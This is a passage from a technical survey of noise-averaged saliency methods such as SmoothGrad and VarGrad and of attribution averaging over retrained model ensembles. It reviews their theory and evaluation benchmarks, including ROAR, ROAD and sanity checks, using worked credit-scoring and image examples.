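SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in the limit, but SmoothGrad is more efficient. Agarwal and colleagues tested both on small neural networks trained on simulated data, Polish company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions, with at most 15 features. The two explanations were close after about 100 perturbations, but SmoothGrad's stabilised sooner. In their theoretical bounds, the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, and slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so an ordinary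 least-squares fit would need more than 150,000 noisy copies to have a unique solution. SmoothGrad can work with 50 because each gradient computation returns a slope for every input value.

### How much stability the smoothing guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that the expected explanation cannot change abruptly. If the length of the model's gradient never exceeds G, then moving the input by a distance d changes the smoothed gradient by at most a constant times G·d/σ. They give the constant as 1/2, which appears to be a mistake. For f(x) = |x|, G is 1, but the smoothed slope changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ around zero, which exceeds the limit of 0.5/σ. Their proof drops a factor of 2, and restoring it gives a constant of 1, which fits this example.

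The corrected bound supports the same conclusion. The guarantee does not depend on the number of features, and it improves as σ grows. To test the guarantee, the researchers drew ten close neighbours of each test input, computed the largest difference between the explanations, and averaged this over the test set. The average fell towards zero as the number of perturbations grew, and for SmoothGrad it levelled off after about 200 perturbations.

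The guarantee covers only variation caused by small changes to the input, and it does not ensure that explanations are faithful to the model. In the threshold example, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the scores of Alice and the applicant at 0.405 more alike, because both scores now describe the model near either applicant less accurately. A very large σ would give every applicant nearly the same explanation, which would be stable but almost useless.

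### Averages of absolute values, squares and variances

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input gives the gradient of a smoothed model only if the gradients keep their signs. If a pixel's gradient is +1 at half of the noisy copies and −1 at the other half, the signed average is 0, and the smoothed model is flat in that direction. The average of the absolute values, however, is 1. Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average and note that this version is not the gradient of a smoothed model.

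Smilkov and colleagues average signed gradients and take absolute values only when they draw the map. They found that taking absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, perhaps because the sign depends on context. For example, brightening a ball might raise the class score against a dark background and lower it against a bright one. This is a reasonable argument for ignoring the sign in the finished map, but not for discarding it before averaging, because the ball and its background stay the same across noisy copies of one image.

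Taking the absolute value after averaging introduces a smaller bias. A pixel whose true smoothed slope is zero will still have a slightly positive score, because sampling error pushes the average away from zero. For Gaussian error, the expected score is about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.4 in the ripple example with 50 samples. This bias shrinks as n grows, unlike the bias from averaging absolute values.

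Two popular variants give up the smoothed gradient altogether. SmoothGrad-Squared, in the version that *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) evaluates, squares each gradient before averaging. VarGrad, which *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) describes as a variance analogue of SmoothGrad, takes the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies. If gₖ is a pixel's gradient at copy k and ḡ is the mean of the n gradients, then

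VarGrad = (1/n) Σ(gₖ − ḡ)² = (1/n) Σgₖ² − 2ḡ·(1/n) Σgₖ + ḡ² = (1/n) Σgₖ² − ḡ²

Rearranging gives the relationship between all three methods:

SmoothGrad-Squared = VarGrad + (SmoothGrad)²

When gradients fluctuate by much more than their mean value, the last term is small and the two variants produce almost the same map. This fits the benchmark paper's finding that they behave very similarly. Both did far better than the signed average in that benchmark.

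The name SmoothGrad-Squared is ambiguous, however. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines it as the square of the average instead of the average of the squares. That version leaves out the variance, so it ranks pixels exactly as the absolute value of ordinary SmoothGrad does. Results for one version may not hold for the other.

The choice between these averages can reverse the ranking of features. If the rippled line gains a second feature with a constant slope of 3, the model becomes x₁ + 0.1·sin(50x₁) + 3x₂. With σ = 0.1 and unlimited samples, the scores are:

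| What the method averages | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gradients (SmoothGrad) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Absolute gradients | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Squared gradients (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| Squared deviations from the mean (VarGrad) | 12.5 | 0 |

Over the full range of inputs, x₂ changes the output three times as much as x₁ does. Only the signed average shows this; the other three rank x₁ first because of its ripple, which SmoothGrad was designed to remove.

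VarGrad gives x₂ a score of zero because, as Seo and colleagues proved, it depends only on higher-order derivatives. This claim is correct, unlike the one about SmoothGrad. Adding a linear function to a model changes its gradient by the same amount everywhere, so the gradient's variance stays the same. VarGrad would therefore give every feature in a purely linear credit model a score of zero. It measures where the model's response varies, which may well coincide with important regions of a photograph, but it does not measure how strongly or in which direction a feature moves the output.

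### Choosing the noise level

The noise level σ is part of what is being estimated, because each σ defines a different smoothed model. A difference between maps made with different values of σ is therefore not instability in the ordinary sense. The number of samples affects only the precision of the estimate.

People often choose σ by trying several values. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried five noise levels from 0.02 to 0.30 and sample counts between 20 and 300. Wang and colleagues list sensitivity to such settings as an open problem for gradient methods. They also complain that people usually tune for a higher evaluation score without a clear reason why the chosen value should produce a better explanation of the model.

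Software defaults can matter more than this advice. Captum's *NoiseTunnel*, which implements SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, defaults to 5 samples and a standard deviation of 1.0, whatever the range of the inputs. Many ImageNet models take pixel values rescaled to between about −2.1 and 2.6, and for these a standard deviation of 1.0 is 21% of the range, close to the usual recommendation. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals the entire range, and more than 60% of the noisy values would fall outside that range. Five samples are also very few, and in the ripple example they would leave a standard error of 1.6 on a true slope of 1. The documentation for *VarGrad* in Xplique, another library, recommends scaling the noise to about 20% of the input range and uses 50 samples in its example.

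### Other kernels and adaptive noise

The noise does not have to be Gaussian. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, treat SmoothGrad as one case of a general formula. They choose a kernel φ, a function that says how much weight each displacement t should get, and a distribution p from which to draw the displacements. The estimate is

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(x − tᵢ)·φ(tᵢ)/p(tᵢ)

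Gradients can be averaged over N noisy copies of an input, with the noise drawn from a distribution p and each gradient weighted by the ratio of a smoothing kernel φ to p. The expected value of this average is the gradient of the model smoothed with φ. The average converges to that gradient as N grows, and the choice of p affects only how quickly it converges. If p and φ are the same Gaussian, the ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to SmoothGrad. The same framework covers NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the model's weights instead of its inputs.

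The paper compared five kernels on four measures and concluded that the Gaussian, Poisson and rectangular kernels were all convincing choices. The differences were mostly small, and some may be sampling error. Two of the kernels, "hyperbolic" and "sigmoid", happen to be the same curve at different scales, and the paper's rule for setting the width removes the difference in scale, so they should give the same results apart from sampling error. On a measure of whether explanations stay the same when the whole dataset shifts by a constant, they scored 0.5966 and 0.5921 when smoothing over inputs. That gap is nearly as wide as the range across all five kernels, 0.5921 to 0.5972, which suggests that the apparent ranking on this measure could easily be chance.

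The width rule still depends on judgement, since it sets the noise so that 90% or 95% of displacements are smaller than the distance from the dataset's mean value to its maximum. For rescaled ImageNet images with a mean near zero, the 95% version gives a Gaussian σ of about 28% of the range, well above what Smilkov and colleagues recommended.

*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, another 2024 paper from the same group, takes the opposite approach. Zhou, Wang and colleagues object that SmoothGrad evaluates the model on images with impossible pixel values. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 20% of the pixel range to 1,000 ImageNet images, an average of 12.62% of the noisy values were darker than black or brighter than white. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, sets each pixel's noise level in proportion to its distance from the nearer end of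 the range. At the recommended setting, the standard deviation is that distance divided by about 2.24, so at most 2.5% of the noisy values for any pixel are out of range. A mid-grey pixel gets noise of 22% of the range, a pixel 5% from black gets about 2%, and a pure black or white pixel gets none.

AdaptGrad's maps looked cleaner and more detailed, and they scored higher on sparseness, which measures how concentrated a map is on a few pixels. On the VGG16 network, sparseness was 0.561 with AdaptGrad, 0.533 with SmoothGrad and 0.542 with raw gradients. Zhou, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such measures evaluate an explanation only indirectly. Sparseness doesn't measure how the map relates to the model. They also define the harm from impossible pixel values as the probability of drawing one, which doesn't show that gradients are noisier at those values than at others.

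Part of the improvement may come from using less noise. If pixel values are spread evenly over their range, AdaptGrad's noise level averages about 11% of the range, compared with 20% for SmoothGrad. Comparing AdaptGrad with SmoothGrad at 11% would help separate the effect of adapting the noise from the effect of reducing it.

AdaptGrad estimates the gradient of a smoothed model, but because its noise is adaptive, the amount of smoothing depends on the image. For two photographs of the same scene at different exposures, it would explain two different smoothed models, so a difference between their attribution maps could come from the classifier or from the change in smoothing.

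## Tests of whether noise-averaged maps describe the model

Averaging over noise makes saliency maps cleaner, but a clean map is only useful if the classifier relies on the pixels the map highlights. Researchers don't know in advance which pixels a network relies on, so they have tested the maps indirectly. The best-known test removes the highlighted pixels and measures how much accuracy falls. Others randomize the network's weights, shift its inputs, or alter an image to distort the map. Most of these tests date from 2017 to 2022 and used older networks, so their results may not hold for the transformers that now dominate computer vision.

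### Removing pixels and retraining

Sara Hooker, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by a saliency map and replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with an average colour. They then trained a network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts in the map's favour because it suggests that the removed pixels were informative.

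Retraining takes a lot of compute, but it addresses a serious problem with simpler removal tests. A network trained without blank pixels may fail on images that contain them because they differ from its training data, not because information is missing. On ImageNet, replacing a random 90% of pixels cut a trained network's accuracy to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% for intact images.

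The researchers also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the useless features as most important. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed flat until all 12 useless features were gone.

The main experiment used the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). Each averaged map combined 15 noisy copies, and each accuracy is the mean over five retrained networks. The table gives test accuracy after the top 90% of pixels were removed, with Integrated Gradients as the underlying method.

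| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact images | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| At random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Integrated Gradients, single map | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| SmoothGrad | 69.77% | 64.54% | 82.90% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 29.41% | 14.93% | 27.81% |
| VarGrad | 25.25% | 16.43% | 25.15% |

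Single maps did worse than a random ranking, and plain SmoothGrad did slightly worse than single maps while requiring 15 times the computation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than both. The pattern was the same for raw gradients. On Birdsnap, accuracy (lower is better) was 56.08% with a single gradient, 65.02% with SmoothGrad and 12.40% with SmoothGrad-Squared.

Plain averaging did help one method, Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network. On ImageNet, averaging lowered the accuracy from 70.38% to 64.93%, which was still no better than random.

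### The effect of signed rankings

Part of SmoothGrad's poor score probably comes from the way ROAR ranks pixels. In a signed map, pixels with strongly positive gradients rank highest, those with strongly negative gradients rank lowest, and those that barely affect the class score fall in the middle. Removing the top 90% therefore leaves the pixels with the most negative gradients, which may be as informative as those with the most positive ones.

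The benchmark's figures support this explanation. Sara Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels and retraining. The table compares accuracy from the top 10% of pixels with accuracy from the bottom 10%, which remain after removing the top 90%.

| Ranking by | Birdsnap, top 10% | Birdsnap, bottom 10% | Food-101, top 10% | Food-101, bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
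| Single gradient | 57.51% | 56.08% | 78.82% | 78.36% |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64% | 65.02% | 83.30% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.32% | 12.40% | 73.05% | 8.34% |

For both signed maps, the pixels at the top and bottom of the ranking are about equally informative. Those at both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking are more informative than those at the ends of a single gradient's, so averaging may well have helped to find the pixels that matter, even though this worsened its ROAR score. SmoothGrad-Squared ignores the sign, so the uninformative pixels rank at the bottom.

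The sign cannot fully explain the large gains, because squaring a single map without averaging made it only slightly better than random. The gains required both squaring and averaging. The researchers left the reason for future work. Comparing the square of a single gradient with the square of SmoothGrad's average would be useful, because both rank pixels by magnitude and only one involves averaging.

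### Information in the shape of the removed region

ROAR can give an accurate map a bad score because it assumes that a retrained network can use only the pixels that remain, when the network can also use the locations of the missing ones. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If the map is accurate, ROAR removes the object and leaves a blank patch on the same side. The retrained network can still classify the image from the position of the patch, so ROAR gives the map a bad score.

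Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this problem using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after filling them in. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

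The left side largely determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who already had the filled-in image. If the filling is a single colour, a network can recover the mask from the image almost perfectly, so the third term is close to zero and barely offsets the second.

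The masks leaked a lot of information about the class. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

ROAD ("remove and debias") fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and a little noise. Direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12. This makes the mask much harder to recover. It also makes the images look natural enough that retraining hardly changes the ranking of methods, so ROAD skips retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

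The new filling changed the verdict on averaging. When Rong and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first and retrained, the order of the Integrated Gradients methods, from best to worst, was:

- **Single colour:** single map, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad
- **Neighbour averages:** SmoothGrad, single map, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad

SmoothGrad moved from last place to first. The single-colour result also does not reproduce the original benchmark's main finding, since the single map beat both squared variants. The advantage of squaring evidently depends on the dataset or network, and also on the underlying method, because the squared variants of Guided Backpropagation were among the best under ROAD.

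Rong and colleagues judged the tests partly by their consistency, since a good map should do well whether the most important pixels are removed first or last. On CIFAR-10 without retraining, the rank correlation between the methods' rankings under the two orders rose from 0.01 when removed pixels were filled with a single colour to 0.58 when they were filled with averages of their neighbours. On Food-101, which has larger images, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.32 to −0.03. The methods' scores were often very close on that dataset, so small differences could reorder them. Even so, ROAD's ranking of SmoothGrad seems secure only for the small images of CIFAR-10.

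### A preference for blurry maps

Removal tests may also give a map a better score for being smooth. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing parts of bird photographs, neither of which used a classifier. Removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71.0% accuracy, but removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%. At 90% removal, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Removing scattered pixels leaves enough of their neighbours to reconstruct the picture, whereas removing a rectangle can take out the whole bird.

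The 5.3% is about as low as the best scores of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad on Birdsnap, a different set of bird photographs. This rough comparison suggests that a mask can get an excellent ROAR score even if it contains no information about the model. Sara Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while others removed more scattered pixels.

Song and colleagues then blurred finished saliency maps with a Gaussian filter. Blurring lowered accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81, so filling in pixels more carefully did not remove the effect. These counts show only the direction of each change, and many changes were small.

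They argue that blurring a finished map cannot add information about the model, so the better score must reflect something else. The premise is correct, but the conclusion does not quite follow. The average of several noisy temperature readings is usually a better estimate than any one of them, even though averaging adds no information. Blurring could similarly improve a noisy map if neighbouring pixels matter about equally. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a flaw in ROAR, since they score well without any underlying map to improve.

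### What retraining measures

Another objection applies even if the masks reveal nothing. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, point out that a retrained network may use parts of the input that the original network ignored. Suppose a bank's model relies only on income, and the debt ratio carries the same information. An accurate attribution ranks income first, but if the bank deletes income and retrains, the new model can use the debt ratio and be just as accurate. Income would then appear unimportant under ROAR.

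ROAR therefore tests which features are informative in the data more than it tests what a particular model computes. Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that redundant features can make a good ranking look poor, and recommended testing several removal levels to find where accuracy drops. This helps identify a group of redundant features, but not which of them the original model used. Tests without retraining, such as ROAD, examine the original model, but their results still depend on how it handles the filled-in pixels.

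### Randomizing the weights and the labels

A less demanding test is whether the map depends on the trained model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of an Inception v3 network with random values, in 17 steps from the output back towards the input. A map that describes what the network has learned should change as the network loses its learned weights. Gradient maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed nearly the same even when every weight was random. In one example, the maps of a hand X-ray from a trained network and a random one were almost indistinguishable.

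They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the training set. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps again changed substantially, as they should if they reflect the relationship between images and labels.

SmoothGrad passes both checks, but according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), its map turns into a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise as the weights become random. Adebayo and colleagues offer a likely reason in their analysis of a network with a single convolutional layer. In a uniform part of the image, neighbouring ReLU units switch on or off together, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge, the pattern of active units differs, and so does the gradient. The architecture alone can therefore produce outlines, and averaging may make them clearer by suppressing the speckle around them. This makes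 a crisp outline of a bird weak evidence that the network has learned anything about birds.

Randomization can also test whether a measure of stability tracks faithfulness. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) follows two scores during randomization for methods including Integrated Gradients with and without SmoothGrad. Infidelity measures how poorly an attribution predicts changes in the model's output, and max-sensitivity measures how much the attribution changes when the input moves slightly. Infidelity rose markedly once the second or third layer was random, while max-sensitivity hardly changed, so an attribution can evidently become much less faithful with little change in stability.

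Passing these checks is a minimum requirement, and failing them is not always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed as well as ordinary gradients did on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. When an image has a single object on a plain background, a map may highlight that object whatever the model's weights are, because there is little else to highlight.

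Averaging also makes gradients sensitive to more of the model's parameters. Srinivas and Fleuret consider a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = w₁·relu(w₀x + b₀) + b₁. A slight change in b₀ does not change the gradient unless it switches the unit on or off. It does change the SmoothGrad result, because b₀ affects the share of noisy copies of the input for which the unit is active. Neither result depends on b₁, which adds the same amount to the output for every input.

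### Shifting the inputs

Averaging cannot fix every fault in the underlying attribution method. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017) with two networks that differ only in how they encode the input. For the second network, they added a constant m to every image and changed the first layer's bias from b to b − wᵀm, which cancels the shift. The two networks produce the same outputs and gradients on corresponding images of handwritten digits, so the researchers argue that the explanations should also be the same.

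Gradients pass this test, and so does SmoothGrad applied to gradients. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common way to turn slopes into contributions, fails it. SmoothGrad fails too when it averages these products. With noise ε and the original network f, the average for the shifted network is

E[(x + m + ε)·∇f(x + ε)] = E[(x + ε)·∇f(x + ε)] + m·E[∇f(x + ε)]

The last term is the difference between the two explanations. It equals the shift times the smoothed gradient, and it does not shrink as the number of noisy copies grows.

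For example, Alice's debt-to-income ratio of 45 multiplied by a weight of 0.04 gives 1.8. If the bank instead records the ratio as points above 30 and adjusts the model's constant to match, its predictions stay the same but the product becomes 0.6. Averaging over noise still gives 1.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

Integrated Gradients passed or failed depending on the reference image. With an all-zero reference, the maps differed, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. With a black reference in both encodings, the maps matched. SmoothGrad versions behaved the same way. The failure arguably comes less from the method than from not transforming the reference along with the data, but someone who doesn't know how the data were prepared may not be able to transform it. Kindermans and colleagues exploited this weakness by choosing a shift that made a hand-drawn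 cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

### Resistance to manipulated inputs

An attacker may be able to change only the image, not its encoding. In the review *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, Galinkin (2022) notes that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its saliency map almost arbitrarily. Smoothing makes the attack harder because the attacker has to change the average gradient over a neighbourhood instead of the gradient at one point.

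A certified defence has a proven limit on what any attack can achieve. For SmoothGrad, the corrected bound of Agarwal and colleagues gives the limit G·d/σ, where G is the gradient's maximum length and d is how far the attack moves the input.

The guarantee is weak for images. Two vectors of length at most G differ by at most 2G, so the bound is informative only if d is less than 2σ. With noise of 15% of the pixel range, d must be below 0.3 times that range. Changing all 150,528 values of a standard colour image by the same amount c gives a distance of c × √150,528, or about 388c. The bound is therefore informative only if such a change is below 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

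The bound assumes the worst case, so it does not show that such attacks succeed. In the earlier threshold example, it allows the smoothed slopes at ratios of 0.405 and 0.45 to differ by up to 45, but they differ by 0.4. The bound applies to the exact average, and an estimate from 50 copies adds sampling error.

Experiments are more encouraging for a related defence, diffusion denoised smoothing, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model before classification. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated an earlier study of this technique and broadly confirmed that it makes explanations more robust to attack, with minor discrepancies. They also tried it with additional explanation methods. The explanations describe the classifier combined with the denoising step, so if a hospital uses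 the classifier alone, they describe a different model from the one in use.

None of this protects against deception by whoever supplies the model. Galinkin warns that a developer who does not want to remove a bias can instead build a model whose explanations look acceptable. Averaging over noisy inputs gives no general protection, because the developer can also make the model behave acceptably on those inputs.

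### Evaluations on current models

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods, including SmoothGrad and VarGrad, on eight convolutional and transformer networks. The ranking of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. ROAR's ranking comes entirely from ResNet-50, so it may not apply to transformers.

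The measures have also become less informative. The popular faithfulness correlation removes sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the class score matches their total attribution. Nishankar and colleagues found that it barely distinguished methods. *HiLRP* (2026) attributes a similar result to the networks' robustness to missing regions. If removing an important region hardly changes the score, an accurate map and a poor one will get similar correlations.

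*HiLRP* also reports the Pointing Game, which checks whether a map's highest point falls on the object. SmoothGrad's accuracy was respectable, ranging from 0.70 to 0.97 across ten architectures. But Nishankar and colleagues found that the usual version of the test, which draws a box around the object, is too easy to distinguish between good methods. Even when the highest point falls on the object, the classifier may not have used it. Stability did not guarantee accuracy in their benchmark either, since attention rollout was consistently stable but located objects poorly.

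Some researchers now average a different quantity. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace part of the instability in transformer gradients to the way each layer computes its output. A layer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input, as attention weights do. In one dimension, this is F(x) = L(x)·x, and the gradient has two parts:

F′(x) = L(x) + L′(x)·x

If L(x) = 1 + 0.1·sin(50x), the weight L(x) stays between 0.9 and 1.1, but near x = 1 the term L′(x)·x swings between about −5 and 5. DAVE discards this term, averages the remaining weights over noisy and slightly transformed copies of the image, and multiplies the result by the input.

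Wróbel and colleagues report that their maps are more stable and precise than those of existing methods. However, the average is no longer the gradient of a smoothed model, and the discarded term is not necessarily noise, because a pixel affects a prediction partly by changing the attention weights. The final multiplication by the input should also make DAVE fail the input-shift test, as it does for other methods that use this product.

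There seems to be much less evidence on noise averaging for language models. Text consists of discrete tokens, so noise has to be added to the vectors that represent them, and a noisy vector usually doesn't correspond to any token. Galinkin describes a more practical test by Arora and colleagues, who asked people to edit hotel reviews to reduce the confidence of BERT, an early transformer language model. Explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients did not help them, but the coefficients of a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT did. Repeating the experiment with noise-averaged explanations would test whether averaging helps people predict what a model will do.

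## Averaging attributions over retrained or perturbed models

Adding noise to Alice's application, or rerunning SHAP on it, leaves the bank's model as it is. To average out the randomness of training, the bank has to train M models on nearly the same data, changing only the seed or leaving out a record. It then explains Alice's application with each model, using the same method, settings and background data, and averages the scores feature by feature:

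Ā(x) = (1/M) Σₘ A(fₘ, x)

Here A(fₘ, x) is the attribution for input x under model fₘ. As M grows, the average approaches the expected attribution for this training procedure on this dataset. A related procedure is to explain the combined prediction of all M models. The two procedures give the same result for gradients of an averaged score, but not for every attribution method.

### Identical labels, different gradients

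Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that models that make the same decisions can have very different gradients, and therefore different gradient-based explanations. For any binary classifier and any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function g, even one unrelated to the task, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first, but whose score has the gradient of g everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary.

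The proof is a short construction. Suppose the bank refuses everyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 0.40 and approves everyone else. Let g be the duration of the loan, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and define a new score that is positive for approval:

- **Approved applicants:** duration + 0.1
- **Refused applicants:** duration − 1.1

The first expression is always positive and the second always negative, so every decision stays the same. Adding a constant doesn't change a slope, so the gradient is 1 for duration and 0 for the debt ratio. Within the strip around 0.40, the construction multiplies the score by a factor that falls to zero at the boundary, which makes the score continuous. A gradient for Alice, whose ratio is 0.45, would attribute her refusal entirely to her loan's duration, although no change in duration could reverse the refusal.

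The theorem keeps the labels fixed but lets the scores change, since two models with the same scores everywhere would have the same gradients. It also concerns gradients at a point. Integrated Gradients with an approved applicant as the reference would cross the boundary, include the drop of 1.2 there, and attribute it to the debt ratio. The theorem shows only that such pairs of models exist, and whether ordinary training produces them is an empirical question.

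### How much retraining changes an attribution

Black and colleagues trained 500 neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and 200 on each of two image datasets. They did this twice, once changing only the random starting weights and once leaving out a single training record. For the tabular data, they drew 24 networks at a time and compared the gradients of all 276 pairs on every test input.

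The overlap between two attributions is hard to interpret alone, because a model that gives nearly the same explanation for every input will look consistent. The researchers therefore also measured how similar one model's explanations of different inputs were. The table gives the average share of the top five features that two explanations had in common.

| Dataset | Different inputs, one model | Same input, different seeds | Same input, one record left out |
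|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 20% | 27% | 49% |
| Adult | 46% | 83% | 89% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 55% | 76% | 91% |
| Warfarin | 37% | 67% | 92% |
| Seizure | 14% | 12% | 25% |

On Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, retrained networks gave mostly the same top five features for the same person, and these lists overlapped much more than one network's lists for different people. On German Credit, two networks' lists for the same applicant shared between one and two of the five features, barely more than one network's lists for two different applicants. Each category of a feature is a separate column, which gives 61 columns, so two random lists of five would share about 8% of their entries.

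German Credit has only 1,000 records, which fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that retraining matters more on small datasets. Even with the seed fixed, leaving out one record changed about half of the top five features. The apparent disagreement is largest on Seizure, but it may be exaggerated because the 178 features are successive readings from a brain recording. Two networks could rely on the same stretch while ranking different readings highest.

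### The gain from larger ensembles

Black and colleagues averaged gradients over groups of 5, 10, 15 and 20 networks, and the averages from different groups of the same size became steadily more similar as the groups grew. They describe the increase as linear in the number of networks, but it must eventually level off.

Suppose each attribution is a pattern that all the networks share plus an independent deviation. If the attributions of two single networks have correlation ρ across features, then the shared pattern accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance and the deviations for 1 − ρ. Averaging M networks divides the variance of the deviations by M, so the correlation between two independent averages is

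ρ_M = ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

On German Credit, the average correlation between attributions from two networks trained with different seeds was 0.28. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.66 between averages over five networks, 0.80 over ten and 0.89 over twenty. Reaching 0.95 would take about 49 networks. On Adult, where the correlation between single networks is already 0.93, two would be enough to reach 0.95. These predictions are rough, but they suggest that no single ensemble size suits every dataset.

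The formula also shows why agreement between two averages is evidence of little beyond repeatability. For any positive ρ, ρ_M approaches 1 as M grows. If half the bank's models rely on income and half on the debt ratio, two averages of a thousand models each would agree closely, but neither would show the split.

Small ensembles can also leave most of the inconsistency in place. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed trained a simple classifier to tell which of two models had produced an explanation. They converted its accuracy into a consistency score, which is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. For networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, SHAP explanations scored 0.33 with single networks and 0.34 with ensembles of three. On handwritten digits, an ensemble of ten networks scored 0.22, while support vector machines,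 which have little randomness in training, scored 0.94.

This test is severe because a tiny but systematic difference between two models' explanations could let the classifier separate them perfectly. The score therefore measures how detectable a difference is more than how large it is. The X-ray ensembles were also very small. For both reasons, the result is compatible with the larger gains that Black and colleagues found, but it is a reason not to assume that any ensemble will suffice.

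### Selective ensembles

Retrained models give some applicants different decisions, so it is unclear which decision to explain. For 57% of the German Credit test applicants, at least two of 24 single networks disagreed. With ordinary ensembles of 20 networks, the figure was still 15.5%.

Black and colleagues proposed selective ensembles, which decline to predict when the models' vote is too close. The procedure runs a two-sided binomial test on the votes for the two most popular labels to check whether a fair coin could have produced the leader's margin. If the p-value is at most a chosen threshold α, the ensemble returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains.

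With α = 0.05, an ensemble of five networks always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Ten networks need at least nine votes for one label, and twenty need at least fifteen. If 80% of all the models the bank might train would refuse Alice, an ensemble of ten would abstain on her about 62% of the time, and an ensemble of twenty about 20%.

For networks trained from different seeds, the abstention rate on German Credit was 29.1% with ten networks and 16.5% with twenty. On the other six datasets, it ranged from 2.6% to 5.9% with ten and from 1.4% to 3.6% with twenty. In the experiments, no two selective ensembles returned different labels for the same test input. In theory, the chance that an ensemble returns a label other than the most common one across all possible seeds is at most α.

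The guarantee covers labels, not attributions. The test doesn't use the attributions, and the theorem about gradients shows that models can vote unanimously for a label even when their attributions are very different. Selective ensembles had more similar attributions than ordinary ensembles on German Credit, but part of that gain comes from leaving out the unstable cases. Applicants on whom the ensemble abstains get no better explanation than before. Abstention may also affect some groups more than others. With twenty networks, the abstention rate on German Credit was 20.5% for younger applicants and 13.0% for older ones.

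### Noise in the weights

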